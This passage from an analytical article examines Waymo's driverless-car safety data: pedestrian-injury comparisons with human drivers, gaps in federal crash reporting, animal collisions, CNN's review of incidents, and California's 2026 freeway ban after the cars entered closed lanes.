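| Waymo: crashes injuring pedestrians, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 7 | 93 | 93% (about 84–97%) |
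| IIHS: all police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | 64 | about 203 | 68% (about 60–76%) |

The ranges are calculated from the crash counts in the same way.

Waymo says an earlier, peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries. At the rate used in the newer comparison, human drivers would have about 19 such crashes over that distance, so 92% fewer means only one or two. The newer figure is nearly the same but far more reliable.

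The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage records in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo raises the human crash count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that increase, the expected number of crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's seven crashes are still 89% below it. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and it represents average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones.

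The second comparison in the table is independent. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, but its summary has no separate figure for pedestrians. Results ranged from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

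The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the period, and they often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured. The empty trips are a serious problem for comparing injuries in general, but not for comparing pedestrian injuries, since pedestrians are outside the car. Waymo responds that airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is on board, went off in 82% fewer crashes.

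These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. They would be hard to explain if the cars often failed to detect ordinary pedestrians.

### How a good average can hide a rare class

Suppose that wheelchair users account for 1% of the 93 expected crashes, or about one, and that Waymo's cars are three times as likely as human drivers to injure them. Waymo's cars would then have about three such crashes. If they also had four crashes with other pedestrians, the total would be seven, and Waymo could correctly report a 93% reduction despite the higher risk to wheelchair users.

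There is no evidence of this, but seven crashes are too few to rule it out, and Waymo's comparison treats pedestrians as one group. Even if it gave a separate figure for wheelchair users, zero crashes where one was expected would prove very little, because chance alone would produce that result 37% of the time.

The same problem affects collisions with objects. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so it could include companies that don't publish their mileage. Single-vehicle crashes' share of driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human crashes, depending on the definitions. But people often have such crashes because they are speeding, drunk or asleep, and a robotaxi avoids those causes without detecting anything better. A fleet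 could therefore have far fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers overall, even if it hit hard-to-detect objects such as chains more often.

Serious crashes also mostly reflect what other drivers do. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's accounts of 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo car, usually from behind. Only the other six might reveal anything about what the car failed to detect.

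### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order. IIHS notes that this is the only national collection of crash data on self-driving vehicles, although NHTSA designed it mainly to find defects.

Until 2025, companies had to report very minor contacts, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. An amendment, which Waymo says took effect after June 16, 2025, set a reporting threshold of $1,000 in property damage for crashes without an injury or another trigger, such as a towed vehicle. Many states use a similar threshold for human drivers.

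The change makes the data easier to compare with police reports but less useful for studying perception. A light contact with a chain or a bin can reveal the same gap in detection as a serious crash, and it happens more often. The change also makes it harder to compare years. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counts 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. The fleet grew over that period while the reporting threshold rose, so the counts don't show whether the cars were getting better or worse. Companies also don't have to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but IIHS says the others don't, so no one can calculate their crash rates.

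The operator writes the description of each crash and can leave out important facts. From 3,773 filings up to August 2026, Jang identified 2,450 separate incidents and used a language model to classify the descriptions. At least 18% of the reports that recorded an airbag deployment in another field didn't mention it in the description. The wording can also mislead readers. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of the descriptions that way.

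The order doesn't require companies to report the data that would most directly identify a perception failure, such as how far away the system first detected the object, how it classified it and when the car began to brake. A company may mention some of this in its description. NHTSA can demand the rest in an investigation, as it did when it asked Waymo for perception data on the collisions with gates and chains.

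### Counting animals

The federal form lists "Animal" among the things a car can collide with, so these reports should be easy to count, but the only published total appears to come from a pet website. Pictures of Cats' *Waymo Faces Scrutiny Over Animal Collisions and Accountability Concerns* reports at least 14 Waymo collisions with animals since mid-2021, five of them fatal to the animal. The figure is plausible, since in NHTSA's analysis of crashes up to June 2025, about 9% of 106 driverless crashes, or roughly ten, involved animals.

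Fourteen reports is very few for the distance driven. By the end of 2025, Waymo had covered about 122 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco alone, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. If the 14 reports covered every animal collision, the cars hit an animal at most about once every 9 million miles. That may be the true rate, but the cars could also have hit many more small animals without anyone noticing.

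The form records little about animals, as individual reports show. In June 2024, before dawn, what appeared to be a cat ran in front of a Waymo car in Phoenix and hit the rear of the driver's side. A copy of the report at Platform Aeronaut gives the car's speed as 35 mph. Waymo (2025) later judged that this crash and two others with small animals had each changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. That judgment is physically correct, but it puts a collision that may have killed a cat in the same severity group as a parking scrape.

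Another form copied at Platform Aeronaut describes a car that left a pickup point and ran over a cat with its right rear tyre. Waymo later learned that the cat had died. The form records the injury level as "No Injured Reported" because that field covers only people. The details fit Waymo's explanation of KitKat's death, though the public copy doesn't name the cat.

Reports of collisions with animals continued after the 2025 amendment. In September 2025, at 11:34pm, a Waymo car in Austin hit an apparent cat that came out from behind a parked vehicle. The copy of the report at Platform Aeronaut mentions injuries to the animal but no damage to the car. Waymo may therefore report some animal collisions that the order doesn't clearly require it to report, and other companies may not do the same.

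In January 2026, a Waymo car with a test driver on board hit a raccoon near Austin at about 3am. Waymo had to report the collision because a vehicle was towed away, according to the copy of the report at Platform Aeronaut. The report says the car slowed to yield, which implies that the system had detected the raccoon. The Austin report on the cat mentions no such reaction. Neither does a report at Platform Aeronaut about a domestic animal that made contact with the side of a car in Phoenix in May 2025. The system may have missed both animals or detected them too late to react.

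### Close calls and the CNN investigation

The federal order covers only crashes, though a near miss with a wheelchair user may reveal more about detection than a dozen rear-end collisions. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near misses, but the bill failed to advance, Maxwell reports.

CNN tried to fill some of this gap with an investigation that Maxwell summarised in June 2026. Its journalists reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. They documented hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars had allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, obstructed emergency crews or driven into flooded streets. Many complaints came from San Francisco, where residents described close calls with pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users.

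CNN also reviewed about 1,200 crashes that Waymo reported between January 2025 and April 2026. According to HeadTopics' *Waymo*, a Spanish-language account of the analysis, Waymo's cars were not at fault in most of them. None of the crashes in which they appeared to be at fault caused an injury classed as serious.

Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. It said that it was working on the problems cities and regulators had identified, and that it had more than halved the emergency calls it made about passengers.

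The reply is fair about overall safety. Complaints and viral videos aren't a random sample, and nobody can turn the complaints into a rate without knowing how many wheelchair users the cars passed safely. But the reply doesn't show how well the cars handle rare classes, because failures with a rare class will be a tiny fraction of all rides. Suppose one ride in 10,000 involves a wheelchair user in the car's path, and the car handles one in ten of those encounters badly. Then 99.999% of rides will pass without such a problem, even though a 10% failure rate would be alarming.

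The complaints don't show whether the sensors missed someone or the planner chose to pass too close. Waymo could find out by checking its logs for each time and place, and could publish the result before any law requires it.

### The freeway ban

California's action against Waymo in November 2026 shows what a regulator can do when a driverless car proves unsafe in a particular condition. The ban concerned closed lanes and police slowing traffic, not rare objects.

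Waymo took its cars off freeways on May 19 and filed a safety recall on June 8, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The notice listed 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that six were in Phoenix, where cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps, and seven were around San Francisco, where cars drove between cones. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

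These cases also show that crash data can miss incidents. The news report on Phoenix found no freeway construction incidents there in the federal files, although the recall notice lists six. The cars hadn't hit anything, so Waymo had no crash to report.

Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*), but by October they were entering closed lanes again. On November 5, three of them drove into an active construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and its spokesman called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

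Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. On November 19 it filed a new safety recall for closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times reports that none of the events involved a collision or injury, and that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

Cones and patrol cars are common on freeways, and a system can detect every cone in a row without recognizing that the row closes the lane. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often can't understand the context.

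The ban shows that a regulator can act without a measured failure rate and before anyone is hurt. It removed only one part of Waymo's ODD, and the company could keep operating on city streets. The DMV went further against Cruise in October 2023, when it suspended the company's permits for driverless cars across the state after a crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The DMV also accused Cruise of withholding part of the video, which the company denied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023).

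A regulator could respond to a rare-object problem in the same way, for example by barring cars from unlit streets at night. But it would first have to learn of the problem. Police and passengers saw Waymo's cars in the construction zones, and a video of the November 6 incident spread widely. Federal inquiries into perception also tend to begin with known crashes, as with the inquiries into Tesla's driver aid and Avride. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash on the day its car struck the child. But if a car fails to detect a cat on an empty street, the regulator may get no report.

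Regulators also have trouble telling whether a fix has worked. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again within months of the June safety recall. In November, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars because most of their recorded violations around stopped school buses happened after Waymo said it had installed a fix. To end the freeway ban, Waymo has to show the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions". The DMV's public statement doesn't specify how many closed lanes the cars must handle correctly, or under what conditions.
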